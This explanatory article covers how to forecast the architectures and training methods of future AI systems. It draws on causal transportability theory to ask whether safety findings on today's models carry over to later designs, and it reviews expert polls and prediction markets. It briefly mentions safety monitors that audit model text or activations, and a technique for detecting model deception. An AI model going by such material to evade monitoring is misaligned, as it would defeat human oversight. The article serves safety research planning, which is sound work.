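# Forecasting which AI architectures and training methods will be built

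## What a forecast of an AI design says

A forecast of an AI design assigns probabilities to the ways a future AI system might work. For instance, it might give the probability that developers will build the system from the same components as today's chatbots, or that they will train it on human writing. Better-known forecasts about AI concern dates, such as the year in which a machine will first do some job as well as a person. Design forecasts matter in practice because researchers can study only the systems they have, and their findings apply to later systems only to the extent that the designs are similar.

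An architecture is the fixed structure of a model's computation. A training method is the data, objective and procedure that developers use to set the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A paradigm is a combination of architecture and training method that most leading developers share. The design distribution is the probability a forecaster gives to each design a future system might have.

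### The parts that can be forecast separately

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each connection between units multiplies the number it carries by a weight. During training, a program measures how far the network's output is from a target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning means using neural networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine the edges into faces, without a programmer writing a rule for either step.

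The dominant architecture is the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for machine translation. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention is the operation that lets tokens draw on one another. From each token the model computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the key of every token in reach by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. It divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function). The output for that token is the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens at once:

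Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In "the cup broke because it was thin", most of the attention weight for "it" might fall on "cup". Older recurrent networks read a text one position at a time and carry a running summary forward, so they can't process the 500th token until they have processed the 499th. Attention processes all positions of a training text together, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. This is why some developers now build hybrid models that replace part of the attention with a method that needs less computation.

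That structure does not determine what the model learns from. Vaswani and colleagues trained their English-to-German model on about 4.5 million pairs of sentences, and their largest models took three and a half days on eight chips. Training with a different objective on different data turned transformers into chatbots. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a very large body of mostly human text, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

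Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model's own good outputs. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A forecast that future systems "will use reinforcement learning" gives little information on its own. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, finds it used in pretraining, in fine-tuning for human preferences and in training for reasoning, and a model rewarded for human approval is rather different from one rewarded for correct proofs.

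Developers also choose what a model does at run time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that didn't write intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and explained at length why that fitted. A reasoning model listed pencil, coffee beans and candle, compared them with the clues, and answered "coffee bean". Writing these steps takes extra computing power every time the model is used. According to the report, progress since early 2025 has come increasingly from such run-time computation and from training after pretraining, and less from larger models alone. Someone who had predicted ever larger pretrained transformers would have been right about the architecture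 but missed much of what produced the gains.

The last part is whether the parameters stay frozen once training ends. In today's systems they generally do. A model can use what a user typed earlier in a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its parameters, and developers change them only in a later round of training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, includes frozen parameters in its description of the current paradigm, alongside large transformers, human-generated data, a prediction objective, several stages of fine-tuning, and reasoning and tools at run time. The report also notes that the later training stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

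Genewein and colleagues treat continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its interactions after release, as an "evolution" of the current paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. The distinction tracks how much research a change already attracts, which is a poor guide to its consequences. A transformer whose weights kept changing after release would have the familiar architecture and pretraining, but a month later it would no longer be the model that was tested for safety before release. A single probability for "the paradigm continues" includes this case but doesn't show how likely it is.

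### Designs within designs

The parts can be combined into nested classes. Neural networks form a wide class. Deep learning systems are a narrower class within it, followed by those pretrained on text, the transformers among those, and then the transformers trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) presents a similar hierarchy as an evolutionary tree, with branches at neural networks (1950s), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024). The essay uses the tree to consider how recent an ancestor any future system would share with today's language models.

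The tree separates disagreements that are easy to confuse. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, both doubt that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well be another kind of deep learning system, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. So LeCun could agree with the mainstream on one question in the tree and disagree on the next one down.

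Crowd forecasts show the same drop in confidence from a family of designs to one of its members. Matthew_Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, had a median of 95% from 267 forecasters in about October 2024. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* on Manifold, where users trade with play money, stood at 44% in February 2026. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests a slightly less than even chance that the first AGI is a transformer, given that it uses deep learning. This estimate is rough because the two questions had different crowds, dates and rules.

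A forecaster therefore earns limited credit for being right about a wide class of designs. In the invented example below, a forecaster working well before chatbots takes deep learning for granted and tries to predict how the leading AI system will work in ten years. Each probability assumes that the predictions in the rows above it have come true.

| Feature of the leading system | Probability, given the rows above | Running product | Surprise if it comes true |
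|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 bit |
| Transformer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 bits |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to reason | 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.7 bits |

The rows have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. None is very low, but together they give the design that arrived a probability of 0.03. Surprise in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability, which here is log₂(1/0.03), or about 5.1 bits. That is roughly the surprise of a fair coin landing heads five times in a row. The bits in the column add up because the probabilities multiply. The forecast assigned the other 97% to systems without text pretraining (0.5), text-pretrained systems with some other architecture (0.4), and pretrained transformers without the reasoning stage (0.07). Anyone who assumed text pretraining and prepared only for the most likely architecture would have prepared for the wrong system.

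A surprise of five bits can come from a good forecast, because the total rises as the forecast covers more detail. It would have been higher if the forecaster had also put a probability on the exact mix of training data. The figure is useful for comparing two people's forecasts over the same set of options. A second forecaster who put 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 in the three rows would have given the same outcome a probability of 0.135, or 2.9 bits of surprise. This probability is four and a half times the first forecaster's.

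The phrase "given the rows above" matters a good deal. Suppose the first forecaster thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning has only a 10% chance across all possible futures, but 30% in a future of text-pretrained transformers. Writing 0.1 in the last row would turn 0.03 into 0.01, a threefold error. Some direct evidence suggests that these two choices are linked. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small language models, of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human chess games, then on synthetic examples of reasoning, then by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the error at the end of pretraining predicted final performance well, and models with longer pretraining also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics showed the same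 pattern. Chess and small models are some way from a commercial chatbot, but if good pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective, then news that developers have settled on pretraining should raise a forecaster's probability for the reasoning stage too.

The order of the rows is a convention, and a forecaster could equally start from the architecture. Neither the class of transformers nor the class of models with large-scale text pretraining contains the other. The translation models of 2017, for example, were transformers without such pretraining. If the conditional probabilities are coherent, their product is the same in either order.

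### Four questions about the same design

"Transformers will win" can mean at least four things, and the same person may reasonably give them very different probabilities.

A forecast about transformers may mean that a transformer will be the first system to reach some capability. The two AGI questions above are of this type. The answer depends on a single system, perhaps many years away, and even if one design leads the field until the year before, another can reach the capability first.

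A forecast about transformers may mean that they will lead the benchmarks, the standard tests of performance, on a given day. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) asks about January 1, 2027, and its 19 forecasters put the probability at 98% in late 2025. That number is consistent with the 44% for the first AGI, because it concerns the near future, while the AGI forecast concerns an event of unknown date. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* mirrors a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush over whether a "Transformer-like" model will hold the lead on the same day, and it stood at 64% in April 2026. The gap between these two benchmark forecasts is harder to explain, because Manifold's looser wording ought to make a yes more likely. The difference probably comes from who was forecasting, and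 neither group is large enough to rely on.

A third meaning is that most people will use transformers. The most-used model may not be the best one, and it may be trained differently. Developers can train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot itself advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher, but it can spread existing capabilities cheaply. A forecast about the leading model could therefore be correct even if most AI use ran on models trained differently.

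The fourth question, whether anyone will build a design at all, usually has the least informative answer, because research groups build so many things. The Neural Turing Machine, a 2014 network with an external memory, was meant to overcome basic computational limits of the architectures of its day, but it is not part of the paradigm that Genewein and colleagues describe. They also warn that a new paradigm may show its worth only at large scale, and that reaching that scale takes heavy investment, with software and hardware that may not suit it. A design can therefore be built without anyone building it large enough to find out whether it works well.

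Each question also needs a rule for what belongs to the class. In one Manifold question, a system counts as a transformer if attention does more than half of the work of mixing information between tokens. A second, on the first robotic AGI, accepts any variant of a "transformer-like" architecture as the main cognitive component. A third, on whether transformers are enough for AGI, resolves to "no" if any essential innovation beyond them proved necessary. A robot whose controlling model does 60% of its mixing by attention and depends on a newly invented memory module would be a transformer under the first rule, transformer-like under the second, and evidence against transformers under the third.

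Even a clear rule can be hard to apply, because developers may not release the facts it depends on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most of the advanced models. Under Manifold's rule for the first AGI, a system whose architecture can't be determined from public information counts as a transformer if its developers market or describe it as one.

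## Why conclusions about future systems need a forecast of their design

Suppose researchers find that a training method removes a fault from today's chatbots in about three cases out of four. They want to know whether it will work on a system built ten years from now, but they have no such system to test. Causal statistics has a theory for an easier version of this problem, in which researchers have experimented on one population and want to apply the result to another that they can observe but can't experiment on. The theory gives exact conditions under which the result carries over, and a formula for adjusting it to the second population. For an AI system that doesn't exist yet, some terms in that formula have to come from a forecast of its design.

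### Carrying an effect from one population to another

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) introduces the theory with a medical trial in Los Angeles. Researchers assign a treatment x at random and measure its effect on an outcome y in each age group z. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and where they can observe people but not assign the treatment. Los Angeles is the source and New York is the target.

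The notation P(y|do(x)) means the probability of outcome y when someone sets the treatment to x, as a randomised experiment does. It can differ from P(y|x), the probability of y among people who happen to take x, because people who choose a treatment may be unlike those who don't. An asterisk marks a quantity in the target. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, then

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z)

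The estimate for New York is the average of the results from Los Angeles for each age group, weighted by that group's share of New York's population. Only the shares come from New York, and a census can supply them.

The formula depends on the assumption that the effect at each age is the same in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language proficiency. Suppose nobody recorded age, and z is now a proficiency score that tracks age but influences neither the treatment nor the outcome. The scores in the two cities differ. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unchanged result may be wrong. Both explanations fit the same data on x, y and z, so the researcher can't choose the right formula without knowing why the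 scores differ.

A selection diagram records that knowledge. It starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a mechanism, which is a function that produces its value from its causes and some unmeasured factors. The researcher adds a selection node, with an arrow into the variable, wherever the function or the distribution of the unmeasured factors might differ between source and target. In the age example, the only selection node points at age. Leaving out a selection node is a strong claim, because the researcher is then asserting that the variable's mechanism is the same in both places.

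The diagram provides a test of whether the formula holds. The first step is to delete every arrow into the treatment, since random assignment cuts those influences. The formula then holds if the measured variables z were fixed before treatment and, together with x, block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome. When z lies between treatment and outcome, the weights change. For example, a drug may act on a disease partly through a blood marker, and the two populations may differ only in how the marker responds to the drug. If no hidden factor affects both drug use and the marker, the correct weight is P\*(z|x), the marker's distribution among people in the target population who take the drug. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) compares the age, proficiency and marker cases and derives a different formula for each.

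### When no formula exists

For some causal diagrams, no formula gives the effect in the target from the available data. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) identifies the smallest such diagram, in which x influences y, a hidden factor u influences both, and a selection node points at y. It proves that no formula exists by constructing two models that match on everything researchers could measure but have different effects in the target.

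Their abstract variables can describe an AI example in which x is whether developers apply a safety method, u is a hidden trait that half of all models have, and y is whether a fault disappears. By default, developers apply the method to exactly the models that have the trait. In the source, experiments show that the fault disappears when exactly one of the method and the trait is present. In the target, where nobody can experiment, observers see the fault disappear every time. This could be because the fault disappears there only when the method and trait are both present or both absent, or because it always disappears there. Observation can't distinguish these explanations, since developers never separate the method from the trait. But if developers applied the method to every target model, the fault would disappear in half of them under the first explanation and in all of them under the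 second.

Bareinboim and Pearl call the general form of this obstacle an s-hedge. It consists of two clusters of variables, one inside the other. Each cluster is connected by hidden common causes and contains a mechanism that may differ between source and target. Both clusters feed into the outcome or include it, but only the larger one contains the treatment. In the story above, the clusters are {x, y} and {y}. A formula exists if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for the effect in question, and the paper's algorithm finds the formula whenever it exists.

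Without a formula, researchers may still be able to give a range. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a way to compute the worst possible value of a target quantity, given the source data and the diagram. In its example, a classifier is wrong 1% of the time in one source population and 4% in another, but 49% in the target, because it relies on a feature that becomes far noisier there. A second classifier, which relies on a feature whose mechanism stays fixed, is wrong 3% and 5% of the time in the sources and 4% in the target. Anyone choosing by source performance would pick the first. More data from the source populations would not remove this kind of uncertainty, because it comes from not knowing what the target is like.

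A statistical pattern may not carry over even when the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a case in which the mechanism that produces y is identical in source and target, yet the probability of y = 1 given x = 1 is about 0.06 in one and about 0.34 in the other. Hidden factors that affect both x and y can produce such a gap. Sometimes, therefore, an effect in the target can only be narrowed to a range, and that range isn't always informative. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) counts an effect as partially transportable only if the range is strictly narrower than 0 to 1. Pearl and Bareinboim note that if selection nodes point at every variable, the two populations may have no mechanism in common, and nothing learned in one can inform the other.

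### A target that nobody has built

A future AI system adds two difficulties that New York doesn't have. Nobody can measure P\*(z), and nobody can be sure of the diagram.

The first difficulty also arises in public health. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024) describes officials who have estimated the effect of the Covid-19 restrictions of spring 2020 and want to know what the same restrictions would do in a second wave. By then the state of the epidemic and people's behaviour have changed, and both alter how well restrictions work. As in the New York example, the correct formula weights past effects under each set of conditions by how common those conditions will be, but here the weights have to be forecast.

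Forastiere and colleagues describe two ways to supply the future conditions. Analysts can choose a scenario, but the result then describes that scenario and doesn't forecast what will happen. Or they can fit a model to past changes in the conditions and run it forward. This requires the extra assumption that the conditions will keep changing by the same rule, which excludes any event that alters the rule. For example, an AI researcher could extrapolate the share of tasks on which models write out their reasoning. The extrapolation would fail once developers adopted a design that doesn't write out reasoning, which is the kind of change the researcher most needs to know about.

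For future AI systems, the causal diagram is uncertain. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the analyst knows, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, and they set aside uncertainty about the graph's structure. If the target system exists, algorithms can help infer a diagram from data. But Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that observational data generally don't determine a unique diagram, and they work with whole classes of diagrams that the data can't tell apart. There is no data from an unbuilt system to narrow the class. The system may also lack a variable that the finding depends on. For example, a method that corrects a model's written chain of thought wouldn't work on a system that reasons without producing text.

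Researchers also can't fall back on observing a future system, because it doesn't exist yet. Suppose a selection node points at the outcome, so the source experiment is useless, but no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome. In New York, researchers could still find the effect by comparing people who took the treatment with people who didn't. Without such data on a future system, any effect between 0 and 1 remains possible if the design changes the mechanism that produces the outcome and researchers have no further assumption to add.

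For this purpose, a design is a hypothesis about the diagram plus a distribution of z. A forecaster who assigns probabilities to designs can supply both missing pieces, though the answer will usually be a range.

### Bounds over uncertain designs

The calculation that follows is an illustration. It combines the transport formula with the ordinary rule for averaging over possibilities and doesn't come from the works above. Let p(d) be the probability of design d. For some designs the transport formula gives a definite effect, t(d), which here is the probability that the method removes the fault. For each of the others the effect is an unknown number e(d) between 0 and 1. The average over all designs is

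P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ p(d) t(d) + Σ p(d) e(d)

where the first sum covers the transportable designs and the second covers the rest. Setting every unknown effect to 0 gives the lower bound, and setting every one to 1 gives the upper bound:

Σ p(d) t(d) ≤ P\*(y|do(x)) ≤ Σ p(d) t(d) + (total probability of the other designs)

The gap between the bounds equals the total probability of the designs to which the finding doesn't transport. This assumes that using the method doesn't influence which design developers choose. If they would abandon a design because the method fails on it, the forecaster needs the probability of each design given that the method is in use.

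Suppose the training method described at the start removes the fault in 80% of cases when a model writes out its reasoning (z = 1) and in 40% when it doesn't (z = 0). If today's systems write out their reasoning 90% of the time, the method's overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to Design A, which works as today's systems do but writes out its reasoning only half the time. The method's success rate on A is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The forecaster gives the remaining 0.3 to Design B, which changes the mechanism by which the method acts on the fault. The expected success rate across both designs is 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42 if the method always fails on B and 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72 if it always works, so the width of the range equals B's probability. Today's rate of 0.76 is above this range, so a researcher who applied it to future systems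 would be too optimistic even if the method worked perfectly on B.

This range describes an average over possible futures, and the method's success rate on the system that developers eventually build could fall well outside it. The method removes the fault in 60% of cases if they build A, but the rate could be anything from 0 to 100% if they build B. Someone deciding whether to rely on the method may care more about whether its success rate meets a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the method passes under A and may or may not pass under B, so its chance of passing is between 0.7 and 1. If the threshold is 65%, it fails under A, so its chance of passing is between 0 and 0.3.

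The table shows how the range responds to changes in the forecast.

| Forecast | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.7, B 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| A 0.9, B 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| A 0.7, B 0.3, but A may write out its reasoning anywhere from 25% to 75% of the time | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| A 0.7, B 0.1, and a third design C 0.2 that only lowers the share of written reasoning to 25% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

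The third row adds uncertainty about P\*(z) to uncertainty about the design. The forecaster now knows only that A's success rate lies between 0.5 and 0.7, which widens the range by 0.14. In the fourth row, the forecaster has looked more closely at the 0.3 probability originally assigned to B and found that two thirds of it belongs to a design that keeps today's mechanism but writes out its reasoning less often. The formula can handle that design.

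Allowing B any effect from 0 to 1 is deliberately harsh. Pearl and Bareinboim also describe their results as a worst-case analysis, and note that further assumptions, such as that a relationship runs in only one direction, allow more results to be transported. If researchers had reason to believe the method would remove the fault under B in at least 20% of cases, the lower bound in the first row would rise from 0.42 to 0.48. They would need an argument for that 20% that doesn't rest on how today's systems behave.

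### Which differences between designs matter

The number of possible designs is enormous, but a forecaster can treat many of them as one. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that analysts can ignore any selection node that points directly at the treatment, and any node that has no open path to the outcome once the arrows into the treatment are removed. For example, future developers may apply the training method mainly to their largest models. This affects which models receive the method, but a randomised experiment in the source has already removed that influence from the estimated effect, so the forecaster needn't predict it.

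Suppose design A covers both pure transformers and hybrid models, which replace some attention with a substitute that needs less compute. If the substitute changes neither how often the model writes out its reasoning nor how the method acts on the fault, both versions have the same t(d), and the forecaster can add their probabilities. Whether attention does 40% or 60% of the mixing between tokens would settle Manifold's question about a transformer AGI, but it would not change t(d). The same detail could be decisive for another finding, since a technique that detects deception by reading a model's attention weights might fail on the hybrid but work well on a transformer that never writes out its reasoning.

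No single list of designs suits every conclusion, so a researcher has to draw the selection diagram for a particular finding, see which design features would add or move a node, and ask for the probabilities of those features. For the training method, "Will the leading system write out its reasoning?" is a more useful question than "Will it be a transformer?", although the second gets more attention on forecasting sites.

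Experiments can also reduce the number of designs to which no findings transport. If researchers build a small version of design B, they can use it as a second source. Pearl describes how to combine studies that each share a different part with the target, and Pearl and Bareinboim report that several sources together can support a conclusion that no single source can. The prototype still has its own selection nodes, which mark where its mechanisms may differ from the target's, because it is smaller than the eventual system and a mechanism may change with scale.

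*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans and explicitly bases them on a design forecast, that the current paradigm will continue. The plans concentrate on capabilities that models acquire through gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights to reduce error. They also favour safety measures that developers could quickly add to existing training, because Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030.

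Shah and colleagues defend the forecast with two arguments. First, they argue that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, and that all three could plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years and continue to bring new capabilities. Second, they argue that alternatives are at a disadvantage, because existing hardware and expertise suit the current paradigm and its success draws research money away from them. They also know of no mature alternative that shows similar promise. They acknowledge that rising computing costs give investors a reason to look for something cheaper, and that their argument is not decisive, since science has seen many changes of paradigm.

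The assumption is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Shah and colleagues' examples of what would violate it are digital emulations of human brains and systems that make minimal use of learning, both very different from anything the leading developers are building. A model with a new architecture and no written reasoning could still count as a continuation. The broad forecast is therefore fairly safe, but it doesn't show that any particular safety measure would work on future systems. Shah and colleagues propose, among other things, monitoring systems that audit a model's generated text or use its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Each version depends on a narrower feature, so it needs a narrower forecast. An argument that continuation is plausible also doesn't give values for p(d), so a reader can't work out how wide the range should be.

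### Working before the design is known

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued in 2016 that safety research does not have to depend on forecasting. He focused on "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build with known techniques and without new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave it a probability of more than 10% and thought it should be the largest focus of alignment research.

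He argued in part that the details mattered little at that stage, because the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on the choice of architecture or optimisation method, and none was ready to use on any system. An approach that worked for even one setting of the unknown details would have been a large step forward, and researchers could check afterwards how much it depended on those details.

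Christiano then supposed that the details mattered completely, so that every design would need its own approach. Even then, he argued, knowing the design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. For example, one team might know the design and spend all its hours on it, while a second team with the same number of hours spends them all on the most likely design. If that design has a probability of 0.4, then on average 40% of the second team's hours are useful, and the first team's advantage is a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Any lesson that carries over from one design to another makes the advantage smaller. He added that the details most likely to be critical are large-scale architectural decisions, and that there are relatively few options for these.

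He thought that whatever AGI developers eventually built would probably use many of the same techniques as prosaic AGI, and so would have many of the same problems, which researchers could study on a concrete model straight away. He also had a reason to consider when a design would arrive as well as how probable it was. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as it would if AI came later, and he thought prosaic AGI was much more likely if AI arrived early. By that estimate, a design with a probability of 0.2 that would arrive within 15 years deserves more effort than one with a probability of 0.8 that would arrive later.

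This is reasonable advice about where to start, since a delay by a factor of 2.5 is a poor reason to do nothing. But the argument still depends on a forecast, because the second team has to know which design is likeliest. If the team chooses a design that it thinks has a probability of 0.4 but that really has a probability of 0.1, the delay grows to a factor of ten. The argument also assumes that lessons from one design will carry over to another, which is true of lessons that depend only on mechanisms the two designs share.

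The factor of 2.5 is also an average. There is a 60% chance that the second team has prepared for a system that nobody builds. To be ready whatever happens, it has to prepare for every design, so the hours it needs depend on the number of designs. With three designs at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it needs three times the first team's hours. With one design at 0.4 and nine others sharing the remaining 0.6, it needs ten times the first team's hours, although Christiano's bound is 2.5 in both cases. The bound also concerns how quickly researchers can develop a method, so someone judging whether an existing method will work on the next system still needs the probabilities of the designs it doesn't carry over to.

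Christiano ascribed the opposing view to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment. He said they thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, that the most likely way to build an aligned system was to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and that humanity would be in serious trouble if AGI came before that understanding. If this is right, knowing the design in advance would do much more than save time. Learning that the prosaic route was going to succeed would be a reason to stop looking for a technical fix and start persuading developers to hold back together.

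Christiano replied that nobody should be confident that a problem can't be solved, because such a claim has to cover every solution anyone might think of. He also thought the work was worthwhile even if the pessimists were right, because trying to align prosaic AGI and failing would show more clearly why it couldn't be done. Developers would probably need strong evidence of that kind before they agreed to change course. It is uncertain how accurately he described MIRI's position. In a later forum discussion, *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a participant who was more optimistic than MIRI admitted to answering a caricature of its view, because people at MIRI said little about what they believed.

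Both the bound on delay and the bounds on effects assume that the design developers build is on the list. Suppose the second team gives its favourite a probability of 0.4 among the designs it has thought of, and there is a 30% chance that developers will build something it hasn't thought of. The favourite's overall probability is then 0.28, and the advantage of knowing the design rises from a factor of 2.5 to about 3.6. If developers build an unlisted design and none of the team's work carries over, the team has done no useful work, and no finite factor describes how far behind it is.

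To account for designs that nobody has described, a forecaster can add a row to the calculation for the training method. If there is only a 90% chance that the right design is A or B, A's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.63, and the range widens from 0.42–0.72 to about 0.38–0.75. The extra row also needs a probability, which the forecaster can't get by examining the designs already on the list.

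## Expert polls and prediction markets on AI methods

Expert polls and forecasting sites are possible sources of probabilities for future AI designs, including designs nobody has described. Researchers have polled experts on AI methods several times since 2009. Those polls show which ideas experts took seriously at the time, but they rarely collected probabilities for designs. Forecasting sites do collect probabilities, but their questions on methods are mostly about whether the transformer will remain the leading architecture.

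### Polls on the route to human-level AI

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build AGI. Eleven worked or studied at universities, and 17 were doing AI research. The participants considered seven specific approaches that the first AGIs might use: neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, a large store of hand-entered knowledge, nonlinear dynamical systems, and mathematical theory. They also considered an eighth option, an "integrative design" that combines several paradigms. Probability theory had the most support among the specific approaches, but none had strong support from more than a few people. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a strong majority thought integrative designs more likely than narrow ones to contribute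 critically to AGI.

That majority had not agreed on a design, because "integrative" covers all 120 ways of combining seven approaches. The participants came closer to a definite forecast when Goertzel and colleagues asked what an extra $100 billion a year in funding would do. Most expected no large benefit, and many said that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. (AI Impacts notes that, because of a typo, some participants considered $1 billion instead.) This view fits poorly with later progress in AI, much of which has come from more computing power and more data, both of which are expensive.

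In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) found no favourite among three routes to human-level machine intelligence, defined as a system that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks. They collected 35 forms at a conference run by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They asked how similar the first such system would be to the human brain, and 32 people circled the option they thought most likely. Eight chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software closely enough that the copy works like the brain. Twelve chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve chose a completely artificial one, related to the brain as planes are to birds. If 32 people circled options at random, the split would be at least this uneven about 60% of the time.

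The share of people who circle an option is also not a probability for that option. If all 32 had believed that the chances were 30%, 34% and 36%, all of them would have circled the third option, and the result would have looked like certainty. Sandberg and Bostrom avoided this problem elsewhere on the same form, for instance by asking for a probability that industry, academia or the military would be first to build the system.

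If the first human-level system turned out to be a language model, it would be hard even now to say whether "inspired by biology" or "completely artificial" was the right answer. Its artificial neurons are loosely modelled on brain cells, but its attention mechanism came from work on machine translation.

Another question on the form asked for a milestone that would mean human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulating a brain, usually that of an animal such as a mouse, dog or monkey. None mentioned a system that had learned from a large body of text. The question was about achievements, so participants had no particular reason to describe a training method, but many evidently thought about progress in terms of copying brains.

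The largest of the early polls came two years later. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The respondents came from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI (43), participants in AGI conferences (72), members of the Greek AI association (26), and the 100 most-cited AI authors (29). Respondents selected the research approaches that "might contribute the most" to developing a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They could select as many as they liked.

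| Kind of approach | Share of respondents who ticked each option |
|---|---|
| Studying or copying minds and brains | Cognitive science 47.9%, algorithms found by neuroscience 42.0%, whole brain emulation 29.0% |
| Combining several mental functions in one system | Integrated cognitive architectures 42.0% |
| Learning, search and statistics | Neural networks 39.6%, evolutionary methods 29.0%, Bayesian nets 2.6% |
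| Resources | Faster hardware 37.3%, large datasets 35.5% |
| Bodies and groups | Embodied systems 34.9%, swarm intelligence 13.6%, robotics 4.1% |
| Logic and theory | Logic-based systems 21.3%, algorithmic complexity theory 20.7% |
| Methods not on the list | Unknown to everyone at the time 32.5%, already known to some researcher 23.7% |
| None | No method will ever contribute 17.8% |

The shares add up to about 474%, so respondents ticked between four and five boxes on average. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets were all popular, and today's paradigm combines the three. But the totals don't show how many respondents ticked all three boxes, which could be anywhere from none to 35.5%.

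The 32.5% for unknown methods means that about a third of respondents thought an undiscovered method might be among the main contributors. A person could think so while giving such methods a 5% chance or a 95% chance, so the figure isn't the probability of unlisted designs that the previous calculation lacked. The category also overlaps with the others. The transformer was unknown in 2013 and is an artificial neural network, so people who ticked only "neural networks" and people who ticked only "unknown" could both say they had predicted it.

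Support for whole brain emulation ranged from 46% in the AGI conference group to 0% among the most-cited authors. The AGI group sent 72 of the 170 replies and supplied about two thirds of all the ticks for emulation, so the overall result for emulation depended heavily on who was invited. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between groups, and no sign that people who favoured a particular approach expected human-level AI earlier or later than others.

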